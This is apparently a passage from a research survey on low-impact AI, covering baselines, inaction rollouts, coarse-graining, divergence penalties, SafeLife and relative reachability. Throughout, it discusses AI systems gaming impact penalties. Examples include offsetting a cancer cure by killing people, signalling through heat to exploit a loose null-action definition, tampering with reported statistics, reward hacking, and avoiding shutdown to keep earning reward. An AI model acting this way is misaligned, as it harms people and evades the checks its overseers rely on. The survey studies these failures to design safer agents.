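Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of their deviation measures in this environment. When the baseline was inaction from the start, five of the eight produced offsetting, and a sixth avoided it only some of the time, which the researchers attributed to the learning process not settling. None of the eight offset with the starting-state or stepwise baselines. The starting state does well here only because the vase was whole at the start.

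The two versions that avoided offsetting did so because they gave the rescue itself a penalty of 0. They counted only states that had become impossible to reach, and an agent that has saved a vase can still break it. A measure that also counts delay gives the rescue a small penalty, since breaking the vase now takes a few more steps than it would have, and this is enough to make putting the vase back worthwhile. Because the measure that succeeded ignores all reversible changes, a designer who wanted to discourage those as well could not use it with this baseline.

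In Yudkowsky's much more harmful example of offsetting, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the Earth's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. If the cure prevented 1,000 deaths a year in some region and the impact score counted the death toll, the AI could bring the toll back to the baseline by killing 1,000 other people. Unlike the agent with the vase, it wouldn't have to undo its task. The cure would still work, but the killings would cancel the reduction in deaths that made people want a cure.

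Stepwise inaction removes this incentive once the AI has released the cure. From then on, doing nothing leads to a world with fewer deaths, so killing people would be a new deviation from that world.

### Inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects if the AI compares only the present state of the world with the state that would have resulted from skipping its latest action. Suppose an AI drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in the air but unbroken, so the penalty is small. By the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it, so the baseline also includes a broken vase and the AI receives no penalty for breaking it.

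The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what will happen if the AI does nothing from a given point on. For each action, the AI compares two of these forecasts, one starting from the state the action led to and the other from the state that skipping it would have led to. In the example, the vase breaks in the first forecast and stays on its shelf in the second, so the AI receives the penalty for the break when it lets go.

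The AI also has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and his co-authors compare the two forecasts at a single later moment. If that moment is 10 steps ahead and the vase breaks after 12, the comparison misses it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, with less weight on later ones. If d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between the forecasts after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, the penalty is roughly

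(1 − γ) × (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

where γ is a discount factor. For a vase that breaks after k steps and counts as a difference of 1 from then on, this comes to γ to the power k. With γ at 0.9, a vase that breaks after 2 steps adds 0.81 to the score and one that breaks after 12 steps adds about 0.28. The formula doesn't overlook late damage altogether, but an AI could cut the penalty by arranging for the damage to happen later.

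Offsetting can return if the AI plans several steps at once. Naiff and Goel point out that if an AI picks a policy for the next hour and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that hour, it can improve its score by cancelling its own effects within the hour. They think this may be an acceptable compromise. Undoing something after a few minutes is often harmless or even welcome, but undoing it after years could do severe damage because people will have made decisions that rely on the change.

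### The door the AI should close

In Krakovna and colleagues' original experiments, stepwise inaction seemed clearly the best baseline because it was the only one that passed both the Sushi and Vase tests with every deviation measure. By 2020, Krakovna had concluded that this judgment was mistaken, because people want some offsetting.

Her main example is an agent that has to go to the store. To leave the house, it must open the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door after leaving. Suppose a broken vase counts as 1 and the deviation measure counts only losses. The sums with the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts are as follows.

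- When the agent opens the door, the forecast shows the vase breaking, so it pays 1.
- If it then walks away, it pays nothing more, because the broken vase has become the default.
- If it closes the door, it also pays nothing more, but it doesn't get the 1 back.

Both plans have an impact score of 1, and closing the door takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. A measure that counts every difference would discourage closing the door even more, because it would add another 1 for saving the vase. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact. Leaving the door open then scores 1 and closing it scores 0, so the agent closes it.

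In Vika's more alarming version, a car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The rollout penalizes the agent for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the default is to hit the pedestrian, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking probably would. Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent may prefer one course in advance and another once it is under way.

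Whether an agent should offset an effect depends on the purpose of the task. If it opens a door only to get to the store, it should close the door again. But if its task is to save a vase by taking it off the belt, it should leave the vase intact, since offsetting that effect would defeat the purpose. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes these cases, because inaction from the start encourages offsetting in both and stepwise inaction encourages it in neither.

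Krakovna prefers to go back to inaction from the start and use the task reward to protect the task's results. In the Vase environment, the designer could give the agent 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 points for taking it off the belt. A penalty of 0.5 a step for deviating from inaction would then be too small to make the agent put the vase back. She told Filan that the original reward was badly designed anyway. In her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this by arranging the belt so the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back.

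This works for vases, but Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using it in general. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with finishing the task. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its points along the way. And an agent that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down.

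Filan's objection in the interview is harder to answer. The benefits of a cancer cure come from what people do with the years they gain, and a designer can't list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna said she wasn't sure how feasible it would be to specify those benefits. This is a serious gap, because designers would have to describe a task's good consequences in the detail that low-impact research was meant to make unnecessary for the bad ones.

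Krakovna also suggests restarting the baseline each time the agent receives its task reward, provided that rewards come only when it achieves something. In the Vase environment, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so putting it back counts as a deviation. In the door example, the agent receives its reward at the store, so until then the baseline is still the house with its door shut. This hybrid handles both examples without a complicated reward, but Krakovna described it to Filan as "a bit hacky" and called the choice of baseline an open problem.

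Standard reinforcement learning methods also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Inaction from the start violates this assumption because the baseline depends on how many steps have passed. Krakovna proposes either picking one baseline state at random from the forecast or computing a single penalty at the outset. Stepwise inaction doesn't have this problem, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it never penalizes inaction and doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action.

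### When doing nothing does harm

An AI's earlier work can make inaction harmful. In Filan's test case, an AI builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, which the AI ought to clean up. The stepwise baseline compares cleaning up with doing nothing now, which would let the pollution continue, so it gives the AI no reason to clean up. The agent leaves the door open for the same reason. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the plant was never built and the air is clean, so cleaning up lowers the impact score, but dismantling the plant would lower it too.

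Restarting the baseline when the plant is finished would protect the plant, but it would also make the pollution part of the default. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart, so that the agent is penalized for the pollution it is about to leave behind. That might lead it to fit filters before it finishes, but afterwards it would again have no incentive to clean up.

In other cases inaction is harmful because of the AI's job. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means missing the next bend and crashing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would not penalize the AI for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. The same is true of any other damage the crash would do. Using inaction from the start as the baseline helps if the car was parked when the AI took over. It doesn't help if the AI took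 over from a human driver at full speed, a case that Lindner and colleagues raise, because then that baseline also includes the crash.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for, as the car example shows. Krakovna and colleagues say that it represents what happens by default and needn't be safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its surroundings nor itself. The null action is used in two ways, and each side has one of them in mind. For working out what the AI caused, the default is the right comparison even when it is bad. But the AI also falls back on the null action when every other plan scores too badly, and a designer who starts with a very large weight is counting on that. In a moving car, this would mean letting go of the wheel, so Lindner and colleagues are right about any system that has to keep acting to avoid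 disaster.

One replacement for the null action is a simple policy known to be safe, such as following the road. But somebody has to design that policy for each kind of task, and the null action was attractive partly because it made this unnecessary. In a comment under Krakovna's post, TurnTrout suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens. In 2021, Kosoy proposed using an agent that hands every decision to a human. That should keep the car on the road, but the AI would need a good model of what the human would do.

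### What counts as nothing

In a grid world, the null action is one of the moves on a list. Krakovna told Filan that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world. A robot arm holding a tray of glasses could do nothing by keeping its joints still or by cutting power to its motors. Cutting power makes it drop the tray, so if the designer defines doing nothing that way, a plan that drops the tray has an impact score of 0.

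Doing nothing is often easier to define for software agents. The agent at PocketOS could have done nothing by not sending the deletion call, and the database would have survived. Even so, whoever picks the definition may have an interest in the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that charges for an agent's risky actions, somewhat as an insurer would. It compares each action with a null action that a contract fixes in advance for every situation, so the operator can't choose the null action after seeing the charge. Otherwise, an operator whose agent had deleted a database could claim that deletion was the default, and the measured side effect would be zero.

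In 2012, replying to Armstrong's first proposal, Yudkowsky raised the deeper objection that any workable definition of the null action has to ignore some physical details. "Display nothing", for instance, allows the computer to run hot or cool and its circuits to emit any radio waves. Yudkowsky also expected every action outside the definition to carry an enormous penalty, because small disturbances grow until they have changed the weather everywhere. To avoid that penalty, an AI would always take the official null action and pursue its goals through whatever the definition left open, such as the heat, the radio waves or the exact timing of its display.

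Another commenter disputed that the penalty would be enormous. If the score depends on what the AI can predict, then moving some electrons adds little to it. The movement may alter next year's weather, but it doesn't noticeably change the AI's estimate of how likely any particular storm is. Ordinary actions could then have modest scores, and the AI wouldn't be forced into the null action. This is a good reply to that half of the objection, but it doesn't stop an AI from exploiting the loose definition when it would gain from doing so.

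Armstrong and Levinstein's wire offers more protection here than a null action does. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never started, none of the running AI's behaviour is exempt from the score. If the AI sends a signal by varying its own heat, that is a difference between X and ¬X, and the score should count whatever the AI expects the signal to achieve. However, an idle AI no longer has an impact score of exactly 0, because a running computer always warms the room a little. The deviation measure therefore has to treat a slightly warmer room as unimportant while still counting a message sent through heat.

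## Scoring a plan by how different it makes the world

The most direct deviation measures compare the world that results from a plan with the baseline world. The simplest of these counts how many things the AI has affected.

### Why every plan can get the maximum score

Yudkowsky explains why the count fails in *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, and their gravity eventually affects, very slightly, atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Given enough time, any act affects everything that light from it could reach, so every plan except doing nothing gets the maximum score.

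A penalty that is the same for every plan except doing nothing can't affect the choice between those plans. In the earlier table of four plans, suppose the careful, hasty and catastrophic plans all had an impact score of 10. At a weight of 0.05, their net scores would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. At any weight above 0.1, all three would rank below doing nothing. The careful plan never ranks first, so the AI either does nothing or chooses as it would with no penalty.

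Yudkowsky worries that nobody would notice this fault during training. A weak AI may have a crude model of the world in which each action affects only a few things, and in that model the count separates low-impact plans from destructive ones. Later the AI learns that every action affects everything, and the penalty stops guiding its choices. By then the AI may be too capable for anyone to shut down.

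Armstrong and Levinstein start from the same difficulty. They write that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but it matters a lot if an AI escapes and eliminates humanity. They propose four ways to measure important changes without counting trivial ones.

### Twenty billion questions

Their first proposal, *coarse-graining*, treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a very long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The designer divides each variable into ranges, and worlds that fall into the same range on every variable form one *cell*.

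The AI then estimates how probable each cell is if it runs (X) and if it was never switched on (¬X). The impact score is the largest difference it finds:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. Without grouping worlds by these values, the comparison would be useless, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, and so every world would have a probability of 0 on one side of the comparison.

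Suppose there are only four cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mild plan | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Takeover | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The mild plan changes the first cell most, by 0.02. The takeover makes the fourth cell almost certain, which is a change of 0.87.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs its best estimate of R. The variables don't need perfect definitions either. A designer could define the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but it would still help sort worlds into cells. The designer does have to leave out variables that are closely tied to whether the AI is on. That rules out the AI's own electricity use, but the whole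 country's use might be acceptable, since the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation.

Armstrong and Levinstein want to use millions or billions of variables, hoping that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They admit that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the score has to deter it before it gets that far. A more practical worry in *The mathematics of reduced impact* is that an AI could leave economies alone and instead tamper with whatever reports GDP to it.

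*Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a test for any measure of this kind. The measure must cover so much of the world's variation that no clever strategy can produce a kind of change it misses. Nobody has shown that any list of variables, however long, passes this test.

A much shorter list may be enough for software agents. The insurance-like system in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a contract that names what to protect, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if, compared with the null action, it changes the probabilities for at least one of these in a way the agent can't easily undo. The deletion at PocketOS would count as a side effect. But this list is made up of things people already know they value, so it has the same gaps as any other such list.

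### More cells, smaller scores

Taking the largest difference creates its own problem, because a plan that replaces every possible outcome can get a tiny score. Suppose the baseline spreads its probability equally over N cells, and a plan moves all of it to N other cells. No outcome that was possible before is possible now, yet each cell's probability has changed by only 1/N, so R is 1/N. If N is one million, R is 0.000001, and the mild plan, at 0.02, scores 20,000 times as much as this one.

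Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, and ten variables with ten ranges each produce 10 billion. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each extra variable to make the measure harder to get around, but with this formula it can also shrink the score of a catastrophe.

They do say that "softer" versions of the formula might work, and *The mathematics of reduced impact* considers adding the differences up instead. Adding is better because, if the AI sums the differences over all the cells and halves the total, the complete transformation scores 1 however many cells there are, and the mild plan and the takeover keep their scores of 0.02 and 0.87.

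The score still doesn't depend on how far apart the cells are. Suppose one variable is whether a lamp in an empty office is on, and the lamp is certain to stay off unless the AI acts. A plan that switches it on moves all the probability into new cells, so it scores 1. Neither formula goes above 1, so no catastrophe can score higher than switching on the lamp. Armstrong and Levinstein, however, wanted R to have no upper limit.

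Naiff and Goel restate the proposal to compare the values of the variables rather than the probabilities of cells. For each possible outcome, the AI finds the variable that has moved furthest from the baseline, and it averages these largest changes across outcomes. A small change in the air pressure in Dhaka then scores less than a large one. But physics doesn't determine how big a change in air pressure is as bad as a given fall in share prices, so somebody has to decide that.

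### Whether it matters that the AI was on

Armstrong and Levinstein's second proposal asks how important it would be to know that the AI ran. If it had little impact, this should be no more informative about the future than many other facts. One version of the formula is

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

𝒰 is a large set of utility functions, ℱ is a large set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI ran, and E is expected value. The AI looks for the utility function u′ and the collection of facts S for which X makes the biggest difference.

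The score takes facts into account because a plan's effects can cancel out on average. Suppose a plan raises a region's harvest by 0.4 in a wet year and lowers it by 0.4 in a dry year, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The expected harvest doesn't change, so without any facts the plan would score 0. Given the fact that the year is dry, the expected harvest differs by 0.4, so the plan scores 0.4.

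However, the formula doesn't weight the facts by how likely they are. If a plan does harm only after a one-in-a-billion coincidence, and that coincidence is in ℱ, the plan scores as if the harm were certain. A designer would have to leave out unlikely facts or give them less weight.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI pick utility functions that probably include everything people might care about, plus others in case of oversights. The AI wouldn't need to know which one was right. It would still need a fair idea of what people value, so the proposal loses some of the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

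Later researchers also used many goals at once, but they measured how well the agent itself could pursue each one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this measure to define a distance between probability distributions over states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein but builds on this later line of work instead of theirs.

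### Whether anyone could tell

The third proposal treats an undetectable effect as a small one. If someone lived in 19th-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had little impact on today's world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at evidence from a later date, perhaps 50 years on, and tries to work out whether the AI ever ran. The real AI isn't an ideal reasoner, so it has to estimate what one would conclude.

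With all the evidence, the ideal reasoner might always get the answer. The proposal therefore supplies only a random sample, and asks what fraction of the evidence is enough to make one answer look much better than the other:

R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10, or for which the inverse ratio passes 10

The sample g^ρ contains a fraction ρ of the evidence, b is background knowledge, and E′ is the AI's own expectation. Armstrong and Levinstein call the threshold of 10 somewhat arbitrary.

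For example, suppose the future holds a million independent records. After a takeover, each record might be twice as probable as it would have been without the AI. The ratio passes 10 at the fourth record, when it reaches 16, so ρ is 0.000004. After a modest plan, each record might be only 1.00001 times as probable. The ratio then passes 10 after about 230,000 records, so ρ is 0.23.

So ρ falls as impact rises. If a designer used it directly as R in U = u − μR, the AI would prefer the takeover. The designer has to reverse the scale first, and the method matters. Subtracting ρ from 1 gives the modest plan 0.77 and the takeover 0.999996. Those scores are too close together for TurnTrout's argument about lowering the weight safely, which requires catastrophes to score at least ten times as high as useful work. Dividing 1 by ρ gives about 4.3 and 250,000, which are far enough apart.

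The date of the evidence matters as well. A murder that leaves no trace after 50 years would add almost nothing to the score.

### Infinite divergence

The last of the four proposals compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their spread and number of peaks, and ignores what the worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways. An unrestrained AI would force it towards the few outcomes that suit its goal, so the distribution should become much narrower. But Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI might remake the worlds for its own purposes and still produce a distribution of the right shape.

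The standard way to compare two distributions is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If an outcome has probability p in the baseline and q under the plan, it contributes p × log(p/q), and the divergence is the sum of these contributions. If p is above 0 and q is 0, the divergence is infinite. This happens with every plan, because "the start signal failed" is certain in the baseline and impossible if the AI is running. Even starting up and doing nothing gets an infinite score, so the penalty can't be used to choose between plans.

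Coarse-graining can avoid this problem because the variables don't include whether the AI started. For the four cells above, using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.0009 for the mild plan and 2.87 for the takeover. It becomes infinite again if a plan rules out even one cell that was possible in the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other divergences with an upper limit, but don't settle whether they would work.

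*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later tested a divergence penalty as a way to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by the designer's formula while doing badly at what the designer wanted. It compares the agent with a *base policy* that already does the job tolerably, rather than with doing nothing. The penalty depends on how differently the agent and the base policy distribute their time over states and actions.

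One of their tests was a simulator of diabetes care, with a reward formula that put too much emphasis on saving money on insulin. By the measure that reflected patients' health, the base policy scored −72,600 and an agent trained on the faulty formula scored −599,000. With the penalty, the agent scored −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the correct measure. A penalty that compared only the actions in each state did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses of insulin can add up to dangerous glucose levels. This is good evidence for comparing the resulting states as well as the actions. (The scores are medians of five runs at the best weight the researchers tried.)

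Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't carry over to a baseline of doing nothing. They prove it only for agents that keep to states the base policy sometimes reaches and actions it sometimes takes there. A null plan takes only the null action, so almost any useful plan would break this condition, and their preferred measure of divergence would be infinite.

Even with a working base policy, there may be no suitable weight for the penalty. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test with three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one, one that hacks the reward and one that does what the designer wanted. The researchers looked for a weight that would rank the wanted policy above the other two. They tried two divergences and two rules for choosing actions in each gridworld, for 16 combinations with 10 runs each. In nine of the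 16, no run had such a weight. They only ranked finished policies, so training with the penalty might have produced a fourth policy that did better.

### A distance between outcomes

Yudkowsky considers a measure that adds up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been after the null action. Demolishing a house would score much higher than nudging a chair. But if the AI came to believe that the world is made of quarks and contains no atoms, the sum would have no terms, and every plan would score 0.

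He therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, a distance that works in any model of the world the AI might adopt. As Arbital gives it, the impact score of a policy π is proportional to

E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖]

where o is the outcome, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and the double bars stand for distance. The distance has to follow the usual rules. For instance, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third outcome is never shorter than the direct way. Ideally it would also apply to an early system that thinks only in chess moves or blocks of space, so that people could watch the low-impact behaviour before the system became powerful. Yudkowsky doesn't know how to write such a distance down.

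In a simulated world, the designers can supply a measure of how different a plan makes things. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, coloured green, don't affect its reward but are easy to wreck.

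To measure the damage, the researchers let the board run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and record how often each square contains a live cell. They do the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two sets of averages, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and creating or destroying one adds 1, so shifting a pattern scores lower than destroying it.

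The measure has some sampling error. On boards with a random element, two futures in which the agent does nothing still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. The error shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size, so 4,000 steps would reduce it to about 5%.

Wainwright and Eckersley used this distance only for testing. During training, they instead gave some agents a simple penalty for each square that differed from its starting state. A penalty weight of 1 gave a reasonable compromise between points and safety on the boards without randomness, but the agents still did a lot of damage. At higher weights, they tended to do nothing.

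The distance is easy to define on SafeLife's grid, and the researchers chose to base the safety score on green cells. In the real world, physical distance can rank harms very badly. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison. This is one reason Naiff and Goel give for tying any measure of impact to what people care about.

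### Hurricanes, elections and poison

Small disturbances to a chaotic system such as the weather keep growing, so whichever plan the AI picks, all the air in the atmosphere will end up somewhere other than where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A measure based on movement therefore gives every plan roughly the same high score. Arbital points out that the AI might as well move the air to where it wants it, for instance to destroy a target with lightning.

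Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he gets apricots and not biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't want to count it as high impact, because many small things could have swung such an election. They propose to count only the changes that the AI could have predicted.

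Whether a formula counts changes the AI can't predict depends on the order of its steps. Suppose an AI knows that its work will change which of 100 towns a hurricane hits, but has no idea which town will be hit in either case. Each town has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the AI works. If the AI estimates these probabilities first and then subtracts, the difference is 0 for every town. If it compares the two worlds first, it finds one town ruined and another spared. *The mathematics of reduced impact* recommends estimating first and then subtracting. Yudkowsky's formula uses the opposite order, since it averages the distances between pairs of outcomes, and so does Naiff and Goel's version of coarse-graining.

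SafeLife also takes averages first. In one set of levels, the agent can reach the exit through a chaotic yellow pattern or a fragile green one. The yellow pattern soon grows back, and its averages end up about the same as before. The green pattern doesn't recover, so only going through the green one leaves lasting damage.

In the comments under Armstrong's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect chaotic effects to cancel out. He compared a hurricane to an event that happens only if an odd number of a million smaller events occur. If the AI controls one of these and even one of the others is as uncertain as a coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is exactly 50% whatever the AI does. Even if there are only 1,000 others and the AI is 99% sure of each, its action shifts the probability by just 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion.

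A commenter called wedrifid replied with a case in which the effects are predictable rather than chaotic. Someone asks an AI whether a certain computer program will ever halt. The AI foresees that the answer would complete a proof, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. A one-word answer would therefore have an enormous impact score, even if the score ignored unpredictable effects. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would tell people that the question was important.

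Yudkowsky objects that the rule excuses harm nobody can trace. He asks whether an AI may release poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. In a city of a million people, where about 10,000 would die this year anyway, a poison that kills another 1,000 raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 1.1%. Measured one person at a time, the difference is only 0.001.

But the total number of deaths is predictable, even if who will die isn't. In an ordinary year the total might vary by about 100 either way, and 11,000 deaths would be far outside that range. If the death toll is one of the variables and the AI adds up the differences between cells, the poisoning scores almost 1. The objection therefore fails against that measure, at least for harm on this scale.

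It does succeed for smaller harms. If the AI's plan kills five extra people, the change is well within the usual variation, and the same calculation gives a score of about 0.02, the same as the mild plan in the four-cell example.

### When the AI's model of the world changes

An action's impact score depends on how good the AI's model is. In the hurricane example, suppose the AI becomes 99.9999% sure of each of the 1,000 other events. Its own action now shifts the probability of a hurricane by about 0.998, so the same action's impact score rises from almost nothing to almost the maximum. Christiano thought such complete knowledge of a real chaotic system was outlandish, and for weather a year ahead he is probably right. But better forecasts could change the scores a good deal for many less chaotic systems, such as markets and elections.

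The AI may also replace the concepts it uses, for example by describing the world in terms of quarks instead of atoms. Naiff and Goel compare this with a person who loses their faith and no longer thinks that private blasphemy has grave consequences. They want a measure that still matches human judgements of impact as the AI's model improves, and they found hardly any research on how to get one.

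Designers can't simply write the distance into an AI agent's model of the world, because the agent learns that model during training (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). If researchers know what an agent is trying to achieve, they can sometimes infer parts of its model from its choices. For instance, the point at which it switches from one medical treatment to another shows how effective it thinks each one is. Such inferences could help researchers check whether the variables in an impact score still mean what they used to.

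A model can also be wrong about what actions do. If it predicts the same future whatever the AI does, every plan has an impact score of 0. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a test for this. Researchers alter one action in a simulator, see how much the result changes, and compare that with the change the model predicts. The test score is 0 for a model with no error, 1 for a model that ignores the altered action, and above 1 for a model whose predictions are worse than if it had ignored the action. The test needs a simulator that already gives the right answer, so it can't check predictions about the whole world.

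Naiff and Goel suggest teaching the AI about impact late in its training, when it already has a good model of the world. People would rate the impact of various actions, and a separate classifier would learn from the ratings without altering the model. This avoids the problem as long as the model stays fixed, but an AI that keeps learning after release could still outgrow the classifier's training.

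## Scoring a plan by the options it destroys

If an AI switches on a lamp in an empty office, anyone can switch it off again, but nobody can restore a vase it breaks to how it was. A measure that compares whole worlds can give both changes the same score, as the lamp example showed. Other deviation measures count a change as harmful when it can't be undone, so a plan scores badly if it makes situations unreachable that could be reached before.

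### How hard it is to get back

Krakovna and colleagues start from *reachability*, which is high when an agent can get from one state to another quickly and reliably:

Reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor. If the best policy takes 3 steps and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the agent can never reach y, the reachability is 0. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself.

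When γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and undiscounted reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches a given state if it follows its best policy for getting there. If a robot gets one attempt at refitting a shelf and has a 70% chance of success, the state with the shelf in place has an undiscounted reachability of 0.7.

The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*:

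R = 1 − Reach(s, b)

where s is the state the plan has led to and b is the baseline state. Suppose the robot has moved a chair and would need 3 steps to restore the baseline. With γ at 0.9, R is 0.271. Without discounting, R is 0, because the robot could put the chair back. The undiscounted version therefore ignores any mess the agent is able to clear up, even if it never does.

Unreachability has a more serious fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call magnitude insensitivity. Once the agent has done one thing it can't undo, the baseline state is out of reach and R is already at its maximum of 1, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. This is especially harmful when the task itself requires something irreversible, because the penalty then gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage. Making an omelette requires breaking an egg, for example, and Krakovna and colleagues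 point out in their 2020 paper that a reward for reversibility would not distinguish between breaking the egg and setting the kitchen on fire.

Resetting the baseline after every step only partly helps. If the robot breaks a hundred vases one at a time, each adds a penalty of 1, for a total of 100. If it tips over the cabinet that holds them all, the total penalty is 1, because that is a single irreversible action.

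### Counting the states a plan puts out of reach

*Relative reachability* takes account of every state, where unreachability considers only the way back to the baseline:

R = (1/M) × the sum over all states z of max(Reach(b, z) − Reach(s, z), 0)

For each state z, the agent calculates how much harder z is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It counts any state that is easier to reach as 0, then averages over all M states.

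Suppose a robot can stand in two positions in a room with n vases, each either whole or broken. The room has 2 × 2ⁿ states. In the baseline all the vases are whole, and the robot can reach every state by moving and breaking vases. After it breaks k vases, it can reach only the states in which those k are broken, a fraction 2^(−k) of the total. Without discounting, its relative reachability score is therefore 1 − 2^(−k), which doesn't depend on n or the robot's position.

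| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Krakovna and colleagues also get a score of one half for breaking the first vase, in a version with two vases and no positions. With discounting, the score is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 when γ is 0.9. This is slightly lower because one of the lost states was already a step away in the baseline.

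Relative reachability depends on which states the agent has lost, as well as how many. Suppose the first of two vases breaks in the baseline, and the agent saves it but breaks the second. The agent can reach two of the four states in either case, but it has lost the state in which only the first vase is broken, so it scores 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with a penalty for reducing *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, in which case it would receive no penalty.

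The table shows that relative reachability rises with the damage, but by less with each vase. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the score and the hundredth adds almost nothing. If every egg is also either whole or broken, a three-egg omelette scores 0.875, so all the other damage the robot could do in the kitchen adds at most 0.125. At a penalty weight of 1, the robot would wreck everything else for any gain above 0.125.

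This also rules out one argument that the weight can be lowered safely. TurnTrout's guarantee holds only if every catastrophe scores at least ten times as high as useful work. Relative reachability can't exceed 1, and breaking one egg already scores 0.5, so no catastrophe can score more than twice as high as cooking with a single egg.

### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in an environment called Box, using the same training procedure as in their Sushi and Vase tests. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move.

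On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. But moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either route.

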